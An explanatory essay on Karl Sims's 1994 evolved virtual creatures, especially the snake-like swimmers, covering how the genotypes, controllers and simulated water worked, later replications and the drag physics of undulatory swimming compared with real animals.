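# Karl Sims's evolved virtual creatures and their lifelike swimming and snake-like movement

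## The 1994 experiment: how the creatures were bred and how they moved

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics artist and researcher, bred virtual creatures on a supercomputer and presented them in 1994. The creatures were simulated bodies made of jointed rectangular blocks. A program generated their shapes and movements at random, tested each creature in a simulated physical world and bred from the best performers. When Sims selected only for swimming speed, many creatures evolved to paddle or wag a tail, and several became long chains of segments that wound through the water in sine waves, like water snakes.

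Sims worked at Thinking Machines, a company that built parallel computers. He had a degree in life sciences, and he told Bauman (2025), in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, that his job as artist in residence was to show off the company's machine with simulations and graphics. The problem he took on came from animation, not from the study of how animals swim. Animators who set the position of every limb control every detail, but the movement easily looks wrong. If they set forces instead and let a physics program work out the motion, it looks right, but it is hard to make the figure do anything in particular. Other researchers had already used automatic search to find controllers for two-dimensional stick figures with hand-drawn bodies. Sims used the search to design the body as well. A lecture on the teaching site Complexity Explorer describes the long-term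 aim as lifelike animation for films and other visual art.

### Breeding by computer

Artificial evolution works like selective breeding. The program keeps a population of coded descriptions, called genotypes, and builds a phenotype from each one, which here means a body and the circuit that drives it. It then tests each phenotype and scores it using a rule called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes with Sims among its many authors, describes this function as a measure of which phenotypes the researcher prefers and compares its use to mating the fastest horses. The program discards low scorers and produces offspring from high scorers. Offspring differ from their parents because the program randomly changes the copied genotype (mutation) or joins pieces of two genotypes (mating).

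The experimenter needs to know how to score a good swimmer but not how to build one. If long, snaky bodies keep appearing among the winners, it could be because they scored well or because the program produced many of them to begin with. The second explanation is plausible because of the way Sims wrote his genotypes.

### From graph to body

Sims's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node describes one kind of block, including its dimensions, the joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can move before springs push it back. The seven kinds of joint include a rigid joint, various hinges and twists, and a ball joint. Each arrow, or connection, specifies where a child block attaches to its parent's surface, at what angle and scale, and whether it is mirror-reversed.

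The program grows a creature by starting at a root node and following the connections, adding a block each time it reaches a node. If a connection leads back to its own node, the program adds the same block repeatedly, up to a number stored in the node called the recursive limit. A single node with a limit of eight can therefore produce a chain of eight similar segments, which tapers if the connection also shrinks each new block. Two connections can lead to the same child node, one of them reflected, to produce a matched pair of limbs from one description. Another setting makes the program follow a connection only once the recursive limit is reached, so that a tail or a hand appears only at the end of a chain.

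The code has no built-in term for a leg, a head or a tail, but certain bodies take little code to describe. A chain of segments needs hardly more than a single block, and one mutation in the repeated node alters every segment. In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay on the creatures, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles notes that such modules also preserve some structure while mutation changes the rest. If every element mutated on its own, the results would soon be too chaotic to follow.

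### The controller

Each node also contains a circuit of sensors, neurons and effectors. The sensors measure joint angles and, where Sims enabled it, contact with a surface or the direction of a light. The effectors turn signals into forces at the joints. Each neuron between them computes one of 23 functions from at most three weighted inputs, and Sims thought the result resembled a dataflow program more than a typical neural network. The functions include sums, products, comparisons, sines, logarithms and a memory. Two are oscillators, one producing a smooth wave and the other a sawtooth, and their output keeps changing even when their inputs stay constant. Rhythmic signals were therefore available from the first generation, without having to evolve from simpler functions.

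When the program copies a block, it also copies the block's circuit, so a chain of eight segments has eight similar circuits. Signals can pass between adjacent blocks. A separate group of neurons belongs to no block and appears only once, which allows central coordination. Sims also capped the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks there. Since mass grows with volume and strength only with area, a creature could not simply get bigger and keep the same performance.

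Sims published the complete wiring of one swimmer. Its genotype contains two joint-angle sensors, two effectors and eight neurons, including two wave oscillators and a sawtooth. The grown creature has seventeen neurons and four similar flippers, each with its own copy of the sensors. Signals to the joints move the flippers in repeated paddling strokes. Sims conceded that such a controller is hard to analyse and that some of its components may do nothing, but he did not consider this a defect. "You can make things more complicated than you can figure out," he remarked in Times Higher Education's *Complexity and art* (1995).

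### Water, land and the scores

To simulate water, Sims turned gravity off and applied a viscous force to every exposed moving surface. The force opposes only the part of the surface's motion that is perpendicular to it, and it grows in proportion to the area and to that perpendicular speed. For a surface of area *A* moving at velocity **v**, with **n** a vector of length one at right angles to the surface, the rule is

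**F** = −*k* *A* (**v** · **n**) **n**

where *k* sets how viscous the fluid is. This is normal drag. A plate pushed flat against the water meets resistance, while a plate that slides along its own plane meets none, a difference that tends to favour bodies that bend in waves. The water itself never moves, so there are no wakes or eddies. Sims called the rule a simple approximation, good enough for realistic-looking swimming and paddling.

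The rest of the physics was more elaborate, with a standard method for jointed bodies and a step size that adapted to the estimated error. The zoologist Thomas Ray reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that Sims called the physics the hardest part of the program to write. The physics used more than 95 per cent of the computing time.

A swimming trial lasted perhaps ten simulated seconds. Sims scored each creature on speed, measured as the greatest distance its centre of mass reached from the starting point per unit of time, so a creature swimming in circles gained little. He also gave extra weight to velocity in the last phase of the trial, so that steady swimming scored higher than a single shove followed by a glide.

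To simulate land, Sims restored gravity, removed the water resistance and added a ground plane with friction. He again scored creatures on speed, ignoring vertical movement. In early runs tall creatures had scored well by falling over, so before measuring speed the program let each body settle, without friction or joint forces, until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

Neither score included shape, grace, likeness to an animal or energy use. The swimmers were therefore selected for speed, with no penalty for wasting energy. Sims suggested distance per unit of energy as a measure for future work.

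### A single run

Each run began with 300 genotypes. Sims used no hand-designed ancestors for the examples he showed. The program first threw out creatures with too many parts and those whose blocks stayed stuck inside one another. It tested the others, and cut a trial short if a creature was not moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous round. The top fifth, 60 creatures, survived. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and higher scorers had more offspring.

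The program produced 40 per cent of offspring by copying and mutating a single parent. It produced another 30 per cent by crossover, lining up the nodes of two parents and switching from copying one to copying the other at one or more points. It produced the last 30 per cent by grafting, which could put one creature's limb on another's body by redirecting a connection in the first parent to a node in the second and copying that node and everything reachable from it.

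Most mutations to numbers were small. Larger mutations changed the structure by adding nodes, adding or removing connections, or pointing a connection to a different node. A single mutation that pointed a connection back to its own node could turn one block into a chain of blocks.

Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5 and produced about 24,000 different creatures. To keep the processors busy, the program started each new generation before the slowest simulations had finished and skipped those creatures for that round. This presumably put bodies that were slow to simulate at a slight disadvantage.

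### How they moved

Sims reported that selection for swimming produced many simple paddlers and tail-waggers, and that some runs produced more complex methods. A few creatures pulled themselves along with specialised sculling limbs. Some used two symmetrical flippers, or many similar ones. Several "watersnakes" with many segments moved with sinusoidal motions. Times Higher Education reported that Sims's video also included swimmers with a corkscrew motion.

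On land, a surprising number of simple creatures shuffled or hobbled along fairly fast. Some walked with lizard-like gaits on the corners of their blocks. Some waved an appendage in the air and rocked forward. Others pushed or pulled themselves along like inchworms, crawled on leg-like limbs, or hopped.

Sims put an evolved water snake on land and let it evolve further, and it began to crawl. The narration of his video, transcribed on Complexity Explorer, describes what is almost certainly the same animal, a swimmer later put on land that developed "a successful side-winding ability". Selection in water had already shaped this creature's body, so it doesn't count as a second, independent appearance of the snake form. Sims's list of gaits from the walking runs includes lizards and inchworms but no snakes, which is a little surprising, since Lehman and colleagues recall that snake-like motion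 was one of the things hoped for on land from the start.

Sims himself made the snake comparison, in his technical paper on swimming, walking, jumping and following. In his companion paper on competition, where pairs of creatures fight for a cube, he mentions an inchworm style and a crab-like creature but no snake. The video narration doesn't call anything a snake either, although "side-winding" comes close, and it says that some swimmers "developed strategies similar to those in real life". Sims gave no animal name to the blocks with wagging tails. "Tadpole" would suit them, but the word appears in neither paper nor in the narration. Other writers soon adopted the snake comparison, and Times Higher Education had described "snake-like creatures that wiggle" by October 1995.

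### Specimens without a census

Sims (1994) says on *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for the four-minute video, that the creatures in it come from many independent simulations. He presented a selection of the most successful creatures from these runs. He did not say how many runs there were or how many produced a snake, a paddler or a tail-wagger; the quantities are recorded only as "several", "a few" and "a large number". He also did not compare the movements with measurements from real animals, such as the length or speed of the wave along the body.

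Like a case report in medicine, the experiment shows that something can happen, but not how often. Selection for speed, in this simulated water and with this way of coding bodies, can produce a segmented swimmer that undulates. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many separate runs produced a snake, but those counts are missing, and the "several" watersnakes could have come from several runs or fewer. Counting creatures wouldn't be enough, because members of an interbreeding population become similar, so a run yields something closer to one result than to 300. The runs weren't all separate either, since in a few cases Sims started one with genotypes from another.

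Ray's statement that Sims evolved the creatures with no human intervention is true within a single run. Between runs, Sims could choose which creatures to breed from next, and he recommended choosing by appearance as a convenient way for a user to keep some influence. He did not say whether he had used this method to produce any of the creatures he showed.

Ray (1996), in *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, observed that Sims presented his results "in the style of natural history", describing the form and behaviour of individuals, where an engineer would have plotted speed against generations. Ray thought this suited the purpose, which was to find a variety of solutions rather than the single best one. He also noted that some of the creatures looked familiar, including the snake and the crab, while others did their tasks well with "completely unfamiliar patterns of movement and form". He compared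 the whole collection to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of early animal forms, many of which left no descendants. Retellings of the snakes tend to omit the unfamiliar creatures, which suggests more convergence with biology than the full set supports.

Ray's own experience gives some support to the other explanation for the snakes, that the coding scheme readily produces long bodies. When he built a derivative of Sims's system, he found a chain of more than sixty blocks that twisted and writhed, using random search without any breeding. His program differed from Sims's in many details, so this is only suggestive, but selection may not have had to invent the long jointed body. For the water snakes, it may have done more to turn a writhing chain into one that travels.

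The last difficulty is that, according to Hayles, people who watch the video invariably credit the creatures with motives and goals, even when they know they are watching a computer program. They cheer the winners, urge on the losers and laugh at the bunglers. She bases this on her own reaction and those of audiences she has seen. She does not regard the response as a plain mistake, because Sims chose the goals, chose which creatures to render and rendered them as bodies in space, and these choices invite a story. Some of the staging is easy to miss, such as the narration's mention that several copies of one evolved creature can share a scene. This is presumably how the "school" of water snakes in one of Ray's illustrations came about, since Sims had tested his swimmers for speed, one at a time, and their scores did not reward schooling.

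Hayles opens by describing the creatures as yearning for the light and learning to undulate like snakes. The creatures bred to follow light did have light sensors, which Sims enabled for that task, but a water snake bred only for speed had no destination to sense. It also learned nothing in its ten seconds of life, because the changes took place between generations, in the genotypes. Viewers supply the purpose its movement seems to have, but the waves along its body are real features of the simulated motion, and anyone can look for them again in a new set of runs.

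## Later experiments: do the same movements appear again?

For several years, few people checked whether the same movements would appear again. Sims's system needed a parallel supercomputer and a custom physics program, and most researchers who followed him evolved controllers for bodies they had designed themselves. By 1999, ordinary PCs were fast enough to run such experiments, and companies had begun to sell general-purpose physics software. Taylor and Massey were working for one of these companies, MathEngine, when they wrote a new version of Sims's system from his published description. They describe it in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001).

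### Snakes on a desktop computer

Taylor and Massey kept Sims's genotype graph, neuron types and mating methods. They also usually used the same population size, number of generations and share of survivors. A run took four to eight hours on one PC.

They replaced the rectangular blocks with round-ended cylinders because the computer could check those for collisions more quickly. They also made each joint signal set a target angle for the joint to push towards, rather than a force as in Sims's creatures. Early trials suggested that useful movements evolved much faster this way. The maximum number of body parts was usually between four and ten, depending on the run, so even the longest snake was fairly short.

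A "large proportion" of the swimmers were snake-like. Taylor and Massey showed two of these, captioned "Tadpole" and "Long Nosed Snake". Other swimmers spiralled like corkscrews or pushed at the water with appendages, in styles that Taylor and Massey likened to breaststroke and to kicking with two legs. All these movements resemble those Sims had shown, although Taylor and Massey used different physics software and differently shaped parts.

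Two of Taylor and Massey's choices make their work weaker as independent confirmation. The first was to make the program favour sine-wave and sawtooth oscillators over other components when picking parts for new controllers. An oscillator wired to a joint that seeks a target angle makes the joint swing back and forth immediately, without further evolution. Snake-like movement also requires each joint to lag a little behind its neighbour, so that a wave travels along the body. If all the joints swing in step, the chain only curls one way and then the other. The settings didn't supply this lag, but they did make rhythmic creatures common from the start, so the abundance of such creatures at the end can't all be credited to selection for speed.

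Taylor and Massey's second choice was which runs to finish. They often inspected a run after a few generations and continued it only if interesting or unusual creatures seemed to be evolving. The "large proportion" is therefore a proportion of what they decided to keep. It is hard to tell which way this biased the result, because a preference for variety would make a common form rarer, while a preference for lifelike movement would favour snakes. They don't report how many runs they started or abandoned, so the frequency of snakes remains about as uncertain as it was after Sims's work.

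If Sims's genotype makes long chains easy to produce, as Ray's sixty-block writhing creature suggested, later programs that kept the genotype will produce them easily too.

### A snake without oscillators

Miconi and Channon (2005), in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, removed the two features most likely to favour snakes. They replaced oscillators and the rest of Sims's large set of functions with standard artificial neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, so steady inputs give a steady output. They also banned loops in the genotype graph, so a node could no longer produce a row of similar segments. A chain of six segments needed six separate descriptions, each with its own neurons. The only repetition left was the mirror-image copying of limbs.

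They kept the rectangular blocks, the local circuit in each block, and crossover and grafting in slightly altered form. All joints were hinges, and the signal to each joint set its target turning speed. They evolved creatures only on land.

The experiment consisted of 15 runs, each with a population of 500 creatures and 500,000 cycles of breeding. In each cycle, the program drew three creatures at random, deleted the worst and replaced it with offspring from the other two. Each trial lasted 100 simulated seconds and measured how far a creature travelled in one fixed direction. The first eighth of the trial did not count, so a tall creature gained little by falling over.

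One run never produced an effective way of moving. Another started to improve very late and was still poor when the experiment ended. The creatures from the other runs fell into several types, including crawlers that pulled themselves along with a pair of limbs, bouncers that jumped by oscillating their joints very quickly, and snakes that undulated. Miconi and Channon show a snake from one run but don't say how many of the 15 produced one.

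To find out how the snake worked, they disabled neurons one at a time and watched which losses affected its movement. The working part of the circuit was a cascade, in which angle sensors at some joints drove the motors at others. The last segment, for example, turned at a speed that depended on the angle of the joint before it. A simplified version, ignoring the S-shaped curve and the limits on the motors, shows why this makes a wave. Let *θ*₁ be the angle of one joint and *θ*₂ the angle of the next, and let the second joint turn at a speed proportional to the first joint's angle:

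d*θ*₂/d*t* = *k* *θ*₁

If the first joint's angle sets the second joint's speed, and the first swings as *θ*₁ = sin *ωt*, then the second swings as *θ*₂ = (*k*/*ω*) sin(*ωt* − 90°), a quarter of a cycle later. A third joint driven by the second in the same way would lag by another quarter. The joints therefore bend one after another, forming a travelling wave with the lag that a snake needs.

The first swing also has to come from somewhere. Miconi and Channon explain the rhythm most fully for one of their crawlers, and say that similar considerations apply to the snake. In each of the crawler's arms, the lower joint turns in the same direction as the upper joint's angle, and the upper joint turns against the lower joint's angle. In the same simplified form:

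d*θ*_upper/d*t* = −*a* *θ*_lower  and  d*θ*_lower/d*t* = *b* *θ*_upper

Together these give d²*θ*_upper/d*t*² = −*ab* *θ*_upper, the equation of a pendulum making small swings. Neither joint has an oscillator, but each keeps the other moving, and the constants in the neurons start the motion.

Miconi and Channon's experiment is the strongest test of whether Sims's building blocks were needed. Taylor and Massey had kept both the oscillators and the repeated segments, and made the oscillators more common. Miconi and Channon used neither, but selection for distance still produced a jointed chain and a circuit that sent waves along it. Both features could still make snakes more common without being necessary. This snake also pushed against the ground, so its success doesn't show how often a snake would win in water.

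Judging by eye, Miconi and Channon thought the creatures in Taylor and Massey's earlier replication compared poorly with Sims's and with their own, though they conceded that any such judgement was partly subjective. They suggested that a fairer test would compare the speed of a creature's limbs with the speed of the whole animal, since limbs that move quickly while the body moves slowly are wasting effort. However, they reported no such figures for Taylor and Massey's creatures. The comparison is also loose because those creatures were mostly swimmers, while Miconi and Channon's were all walkers.

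Miconi and Channon's criticism of Sims is stronger. They wrote that his papers lacked information on crucial parts of the system, which had hindered replication. Like Taylor and Massey, he had also described his results only in words and pictures. Miconi and Channon released their own source code. Sims also didn't discuss a limitation of mirrored limbs. Because the two copies share the same wiring, the parent block can't send different signals to the left and right limbs or tell their signals apart.

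### More runs and more names

*Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (Krčah, 2007) describes a more literal reimplementation, done in Prague, that reproduced all the body and control properties of Sims's creatures and produced a variety of swimming and walking strategies. Krčah then added a rule to the search method that divided the population into species so that one early success would not take over. In a talk on *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) reported 30 runs for each configuration and counted a run as failed if it had not reached a set score within 30,000 tests.

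The outcome of a run can depend heavily on the first generation. When the random starting creatures had two nodes in their graphs, 3 per cent of runs failed, compared with 93 per cent when they had four. The thesis on the same system, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), also reports that the choice of neuron functions had no significant effect on evolution, which fits with Miconi and Channon's success without oscillators. Krčah's tasks included swimming, but he measured how quickly a run reached its target, which doesn't distinguish a paddler from a snake if both reach it equally quickly.

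In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami (2006) kept Sims's blocks, neural networks and genotype graphs but evolved only land creatures, because their physics software did not simulate fluids. Selection for forward progress produced many of the gaits that Sims had found. They list two-legged and four-legged walking, motion like that of caterpillars, snakes and lizards, and awkward rolling and pushing. They caption one pictured creature only with a question mark. The paper is another report of snake-like motion on land, again without a count. They then evolved creatures to throw a block as far as possible, which produced an even wider range of techniques.

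### Soft bodies

All these creatures were made of joined rigid parts, a construction that already suggests certain animals. Later researchers replaced the parts with a block of small elastic cubes, called voxels, some of which swell and shrink like muscle. Some of the soft creatures that Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved on land moved like inchworms, and others galloped. Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017) then compared soft locomotion on land and in water in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*.

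In their system a genotype is a mathematical function that takes the coordinates of a voxel and returns whether the voxel exists, whether it is active and when in the cycle it swells. All the active voxels in a creature share one frequency, so rhythm is built in. Neighbouring voxels tend to get similar timing because their coordinates are similar. A gradual change in timing from one end of a body to the other would make a wave travel along it, so waves should be at least as easy to produce here as in Sims's system.

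But most of the successful swimmers that Corucci and colleagues sampled beat the water with tentacle-like appendages rather than undulating. Many of these appendages were passive tissue that trailed and flexed. Some swimmers flapped wings, and one of the fastest used what the researchers call "some kind of undulatory locomotion". This counts against the idea that selection in simple simulated water reliably produces snake-like swimmers. The comparison with Sims isn't exact, though, because Corucci's program also rewarded creatures for using fewer voxels and fewer active ones, and it grew them inside a limited box, which leaves little room for a long thin chain.

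Corucci and colleagues ran each condition 15 times, with five material stiffnesses ranging from 0.001 to 10 megapascals. They measured distance travelled, the share of active voxels (their stand-in for energy use), movement frequency and features of body shape such as branching. On land, stiffer creatures generally went further. The softest collapsed under their own weight, those a little stiffer crawled and inched, and the two stiffest stood up and walked. In water the order reversed and the softest swam furthest, although a medium stiffness gave the best balance between distance and energy use.

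They also moved whole populations from one environment to the other halfway through 9,000 generations, much as Sims had put a water snake on land. Populations that began on land ended up swimming worse than those that had always lived in water, and the difference was statistically significant. Populations that began in water seemed to end up walking better than those that had always lived on land, but that difference was not significant. In several lineages, tentacles that had evolved for swimming became shorter and turned into legs, so a form that looks well suited to its present task may be left over from an earlier one.

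In a short first report, *Evolving swimming soft-bodied creatures* (2016), the team called the swimmers diverse and lifelike. By 2017 they were more cautious, describing the creatures as vaguely like jellyfish and similar to one another. They attributed this to their simulated water, which, like Sims's, only resists motion and has no eddies or inertia. In their view, this rules out fish-like and squid-like swimming. Swimmers from separate runs may therefore resemble each other because the simulation allows few ways to swim.

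### Bodies that the search throws away

Miconi and Channon noticed that a population tends to settle early on one type of creature and spend the rest of the run refining it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* that even small changes to a body can ruin a controller that worked before. A promising new body may score badly on its first test because it still uses a controller that suited its parent, so the type the population settles on may not be the best one.

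Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, measured how often this matters. They used flat, soft robots that fit in a three-by-three voxel grid and have to travel across level ground. The grid allows 1,305,840 usable bodies, few enough that they could train a controller for each one to estimate how well that body could perform. They could then check the choices of an ordinary evolutionary search against those estimates.

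Mertan and Cheney tried two search methods designed to keep a population varied, and in an extended version of the work they added a third that protects newly changed bodies from early elimination. They ran each method 100 times, for 10,000 generations each time. They counted a body as near-optimal if its score was in the top 30 per cent of the range, a generous standard that 308 bodies met. The first two methods found such a body in 17 and 22 runs, and the third in 13. In 78, 38 and 57 runs respectively, the search ended on a body that differed from a better one by a single voxel.

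When Mertan and Cheney had the search score each body by its estimated potential instead of its current performance, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. The trouble came from judging bodies by controllers that had not yet adapted to them. Mertan and Cheney compare this to first-mover advantage in business, where an early product keeps its customers because switching is costly. A body chosen more or less by luck at the start benefits from generations of controller improvement that a better body arriving later has not had.

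Training every new body before judging it seems to solve the problem only if the training lasts long enough. In *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the length of training for soft robots on a larger grid. Among 250 of the best bodies for a carrying task, learning speed had almost no relation to final performance. Short training therefore favoured fast learners over bodies that would have performed better with more training. It also made the high-performing bodies less varied, so a form may keep winning partly because it is easy to control.

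Some evidence favours evolving body and controller together. For the five best bodies on their map, Mertan and Cheney compared the controllers that had evolved along with changing bodies to controllers trained only for the finished body. In two of the five cases, ten attempts at separate training fell well short of the co-evolved controller. They suspect that controlling a series of different bodies had helped the controller get past dead ends, but they call this preliminary because they had needed 300 evolutionary runs to find the cases.

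Sims tested each creature with the controller it had inherited, so his program was open to the same error. The winner of a run was the best combination of body and controller that the search found, which wasn't necessarily the best body for swimming. His long chains may have had an advantage, because each new segment arrived with a copy of a circuit that already worked in the segments before it. Mertan and Cheney name local control of this general kind as one way to make controllers survive changes to the body. If this helped Sims's chains, adding a segment to a snake would have been a safer mutation than most, and snakes could have improved steadily while potentially faster bodies were eliminated after one bad trial. Testing whether a snake is really the fastest shape in Sims's water would require giving other bodies the same opportunity to develop a good controller.

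## Why simulated swimmers tend to undulate

The forces on a bending body explain why a snake would swim well in Sims's simulated water. Sims wrote a rule for how water resists a moving surface, and bending in waves that travel toward the tail is a very good way to use that resistance to move forward.

### How a bend pushes forward

If you hold a ruler under water at a slant and drag it straight sideways, part of the water's force pushes it at right angles to the direction you're dragging it, because water resists movement across the flat of the ruler much more than movement along its length. An undulating body converts sideways movement into forward thrust in this way along its whole length.

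Take a short, straight piece of a thin body, lying at an angle *θ* to the direction of travel. It moves forward at speed *U* and sideways at speed *w*. Perpendicular to itself it moves at *w* cos*θ* − *U* sin*θ*, and along itself at *w* sin*θ* + *U* cos*θ*. Let the water resist these two motions with drag coefficients *C*ₙ and *C*ₜ. The forward part of the perpendicular resistance is *C*ₙ(*w* cos*θ* − *U* sin*θ*) sin*θ*, and the resistance along the piece contributes −*C*ₜ(*w* sin*θ* + *U* cos*θ*) cos*θ*. Added together, they give the forward force:

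*F* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₜ) *w* sin*θ* cos*θ* − *U* (*C*ₙ sin²*θ* + *C*ₜ cos²*θ*)

The first term is thrust and the second is drag. If the two coefficients are equal, the body produces no thrust, however it bends. The 2008 review *The hydrodynamics of swimming microorganisms* draws the same conclusion for thin filaments in a viscous fluid.

Thrust also requires *w* and *θ* to have the same sign, so that a piece slanting to the left is moving left. A wave that passes from head to tail at speed *c* ensures this everywhere, because the sideways speed at each point is then *w* = *c* tan*θ*. The thrust becomes (*C*ₙ − *C*ₜ) *c* sin²*θ*, which is never negative, so every bent piece pushes forward when the body starts from rest. As the body gains speed, the drag term grows and the flatter pieces start to slow it down. It settles at the speed where thrust and drag balance over its whole length.

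In a standing wave, by contrast, the bends grow and shrink in place, as on a plucked string. A chain moves this way when all its joints swing in step. The sideways position of each point is then *g*(*x*)*h*(*t*), a fixed shape multiplied by a rhythm, and for small bends the thrust from rest is (*C*ₙ − *C*ₜ) *g* *g*′ *h* *h*′. The product *h* *h*′ is half the rate of change of *h*², which returns to its starting value every cycle, so the thrust on each piece as it swings out cancels the thrust as it swings back, and the average is zero.

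The general form of this result is the scallop theorem. Where inertia doesn't matter, a swimmer makes no net progress if its sequence of shapes looks the same played backwards, so a body with a single hinge can't swim. A chain of three blocks can, if its two hinges move out of phase. The theorem doesn't fully apply to Sims's creatures, because their blocks had inertia even though the simulated water did not. A creature with one wagging tail could move forward by gliding while the tail was in line with the body and drag was lowest. This may be how some of his simplest tail-waggers swam without a wave.

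### A zigzag swimmer

The speed is easiest to work out for a body bent into a zigzag, with every piece at 30 degrees to the direction of travel, alternately left and right. All the pieces then reach balance at the same speed:

*U*/*c* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₜ) sin²*θ* / (*C*ₙ sin²*θ* + *C*ₜ cos²*θ*)

At 30 degrees, sin²*θ* is 1/4 and cos²*θ* is 3/4. For a very thin filament in a viscous fluid, *C*ₙ is about twice *C*ₜ, so the ratio is (1/4) / (2/4 + 3/4) = 0.2. The body swims at a fifth of its wave's speed, and the rest of the wave's motion is slip.

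A zigzag with its pieces at about 40 degrees is the most efficient wave for such a filament, according to a 1975 result of Lighthill's that Lauga and Eloy (2013) recount in *Shape of optimal active flagella*. By the formula above, a filament with this wave would travel at 0.29*c*. When Lauga and Eloy also counted the energy that a cell spends on bending the filament, the sharp corners became smooth curves, and the wave matched those on the sperm of marine animals.

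In the idealised form of Sims's water, *C*ₜ is zero, so the fraction is exactly 1 and the body swims at the full speed of its wave, five times as fast as the filament. The body slides along its own winding track and meets no resistance, because no part of it moves broadside through the water.

Larger bends bring the body to this final speed sooner but don't change the speed itself. The net force on each piece is *C*ₙ sin²*θ* (*c* − *U*), which is larger for steeper bends. In a ten-second trial scored on distance, the best snake would therefore combine a fast wave with bends large enough for a quick start.

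### Block ends and moving water

Real blocks have end faces, which also resist movement along the body. Under Sims's rule, a block twice as long as it is wide has side faces with twice the area of its ends, so *C*ₙ is only twice *C*ₜ. If every end face in a chain of such blocks produced its full drag, the zigzag would be back to 0.2*c*.

However, Sims applied drag only to exposed surfaces, and in a chain the neighbouring blocks cover most of the inner ends. If only the front of the head and the back of the tail were exposed, eight of these blocks would have a drag ratio of 16 to 1, and the zigzag would reach 0.79*c*. Bending uncovers some of the inner faces, so the true value presumably lies between these extremes. Either way, an extra segment adds more side area than exposed end area, so selection for speed would tend to lengthen the chain.

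Taylor and Massey's reimplementation came closer to the ideal case. Drag acted only on movement across each cylinder's long axis, growing with the square of that speed, and there was no drag on the ends. A snake whose body perfectly followed its own track would therefore have met no resistance, which may help explain why a large proportion of their swimmers were snake-like.

Sims's simulated water also never moves, so it can't provide one of the forces that propel a large fish. The fish accelerates water backwards, and the water's inertia pushes the fish forward in return.

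In one three-dimensional simulation that did include moving water, an evolutionary search adjusted five numbers describing how an eel-like body bent. When the search selected for efficiency, the body bent along its whole length and swam at 0.55 of its wave speed. When it selected for speed, the body kept its front half nearly straight, whipped its tail and swam at 0.63 of its wave speed. Measurements on live eels range from 0.6 to 0.73. All these values lie between 0.2 for the thin filament and 1.0 for Sims's idealised water.

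The fast eel swam 42 per cent faster than the efficient one but used 2.3 times the power. Its swimming pattern appeared only after the score included a penalty for high power, because selection for speed alone had produced unnatural movements. Sims's watersnakes, which swam in sine waves, seem closer to the efficient eel, although he selected for speed and ignored energy. This may be because, under his drag rule, water hardly resists a body that follows its own track, so the movement that wastes the least effort is also very fast. His tail-waggers look more like the fast eel, but the resemblance is loose and could have other causes.

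### What the creatures share with animals

Simulated swimmers may evolve snake-like movement because they face the same mechanical problem as living ones. In *Scaling the tail beat frequency and swimming speed in underwater undulatory swimming*, Sánchez-Rodríguez, Raufaste and Argentina (2023) call undulation the predominant form of locomotion in aquatic vertebrates and note that swimming speed is proportional to body length times beat frequency. The drag formula gives the same relation for animals of similar shape, since wave speed is wavelength times frequency and a longer body can carry a longer wave.

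Common ancestry could account for some of this, because related fish inherit similar bodies. It can't explain the similarity that Bale, Neveln and colleagues (2015) reported in *Convergent Evolution of Mechanically Optimal Locomotion in Aquatic Invertebrates and Vertebrates* among animals that hold their bodies fairly stiff and ripple a long fin, including cuttlefish, rays, knifefish and some flatworms. This way of swimming evolved independently at least eight times, in three phyla. In 22 species, the wavelength averaged 19.5 times the wave's mean amplitude, with a standard deviation of 3.0, although the animals ranged from 2 centimetres to 2.5 metres long.

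Bale and colleagues then looked for a mechanical reason. They measured the push from simulated fins and from a robotic fin with 32 motor-driven rays while varying the length, height, frequency and angle of swing. The push was always greatest at a ratio of about 20. It fell by at most 7.5 per cent between 15 and 25, roughly the range found in the animals, and by almost 25 per cent at most between 10 and 30. They hypothesise that a loss of this last size is enough for natural selection to act on.

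This is much stronger evidence of convergence than a resemblance in a video, because it compares a number across separate lineages and explains why that number is best. Bale and colleagues did leave out one exception, a seahorse, because they doubted the published measurements of its fin. The result also doesn't transfer directly to Sims's snakes. Bale and colleagues caution that animals which undulate their whole bodies may have a different optimum, or no fixed one, and they cite a ratio of 5 for the sandfish, a lizard that swims through sand. The 30-degree zigzag has a ratio of about 7, which makes it much steeper than the waves on the fins.

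Eels are a closer match. *Identification of the trade-off between speed and efficiency in undulatory swimming*, which compares a swimming robot with earlier measurements of eels, reports that eels keep their tail amplitude at 0.47 ± 0.05 of a quarter wavelength. Their wavelength is therefore about 8.5 times their tail amplitude, which is within the robot's efficient range. The eels were swimming along the bottom of a flow channel, so they may move differently in open water. Measuring the same ratio in a recording of an evolved watersnake would be more informative than the animal name it was given.

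An animal can swim like an eel without being shaped like one. Di Santo, Goerig and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of undulatory swimming kinematics across a diversity of fishes*, compared 44 species and found that even tuna and eels bend along the midline in statistically similar ways. Harvard University's account of the same research, *Convergence of undulatory swimming movement across a diversity of fishes*, adds that amplitude and wavelength had little effect on steady swimming speed. On land, distantly related walking fishes also move alike, combining a bending body with alternating contacts at the front. Ishida, Berio and colleagues (2026), in *The undulating tripod gait*, take the repeated appearance of this gait as a sign of shared mechanical principles.

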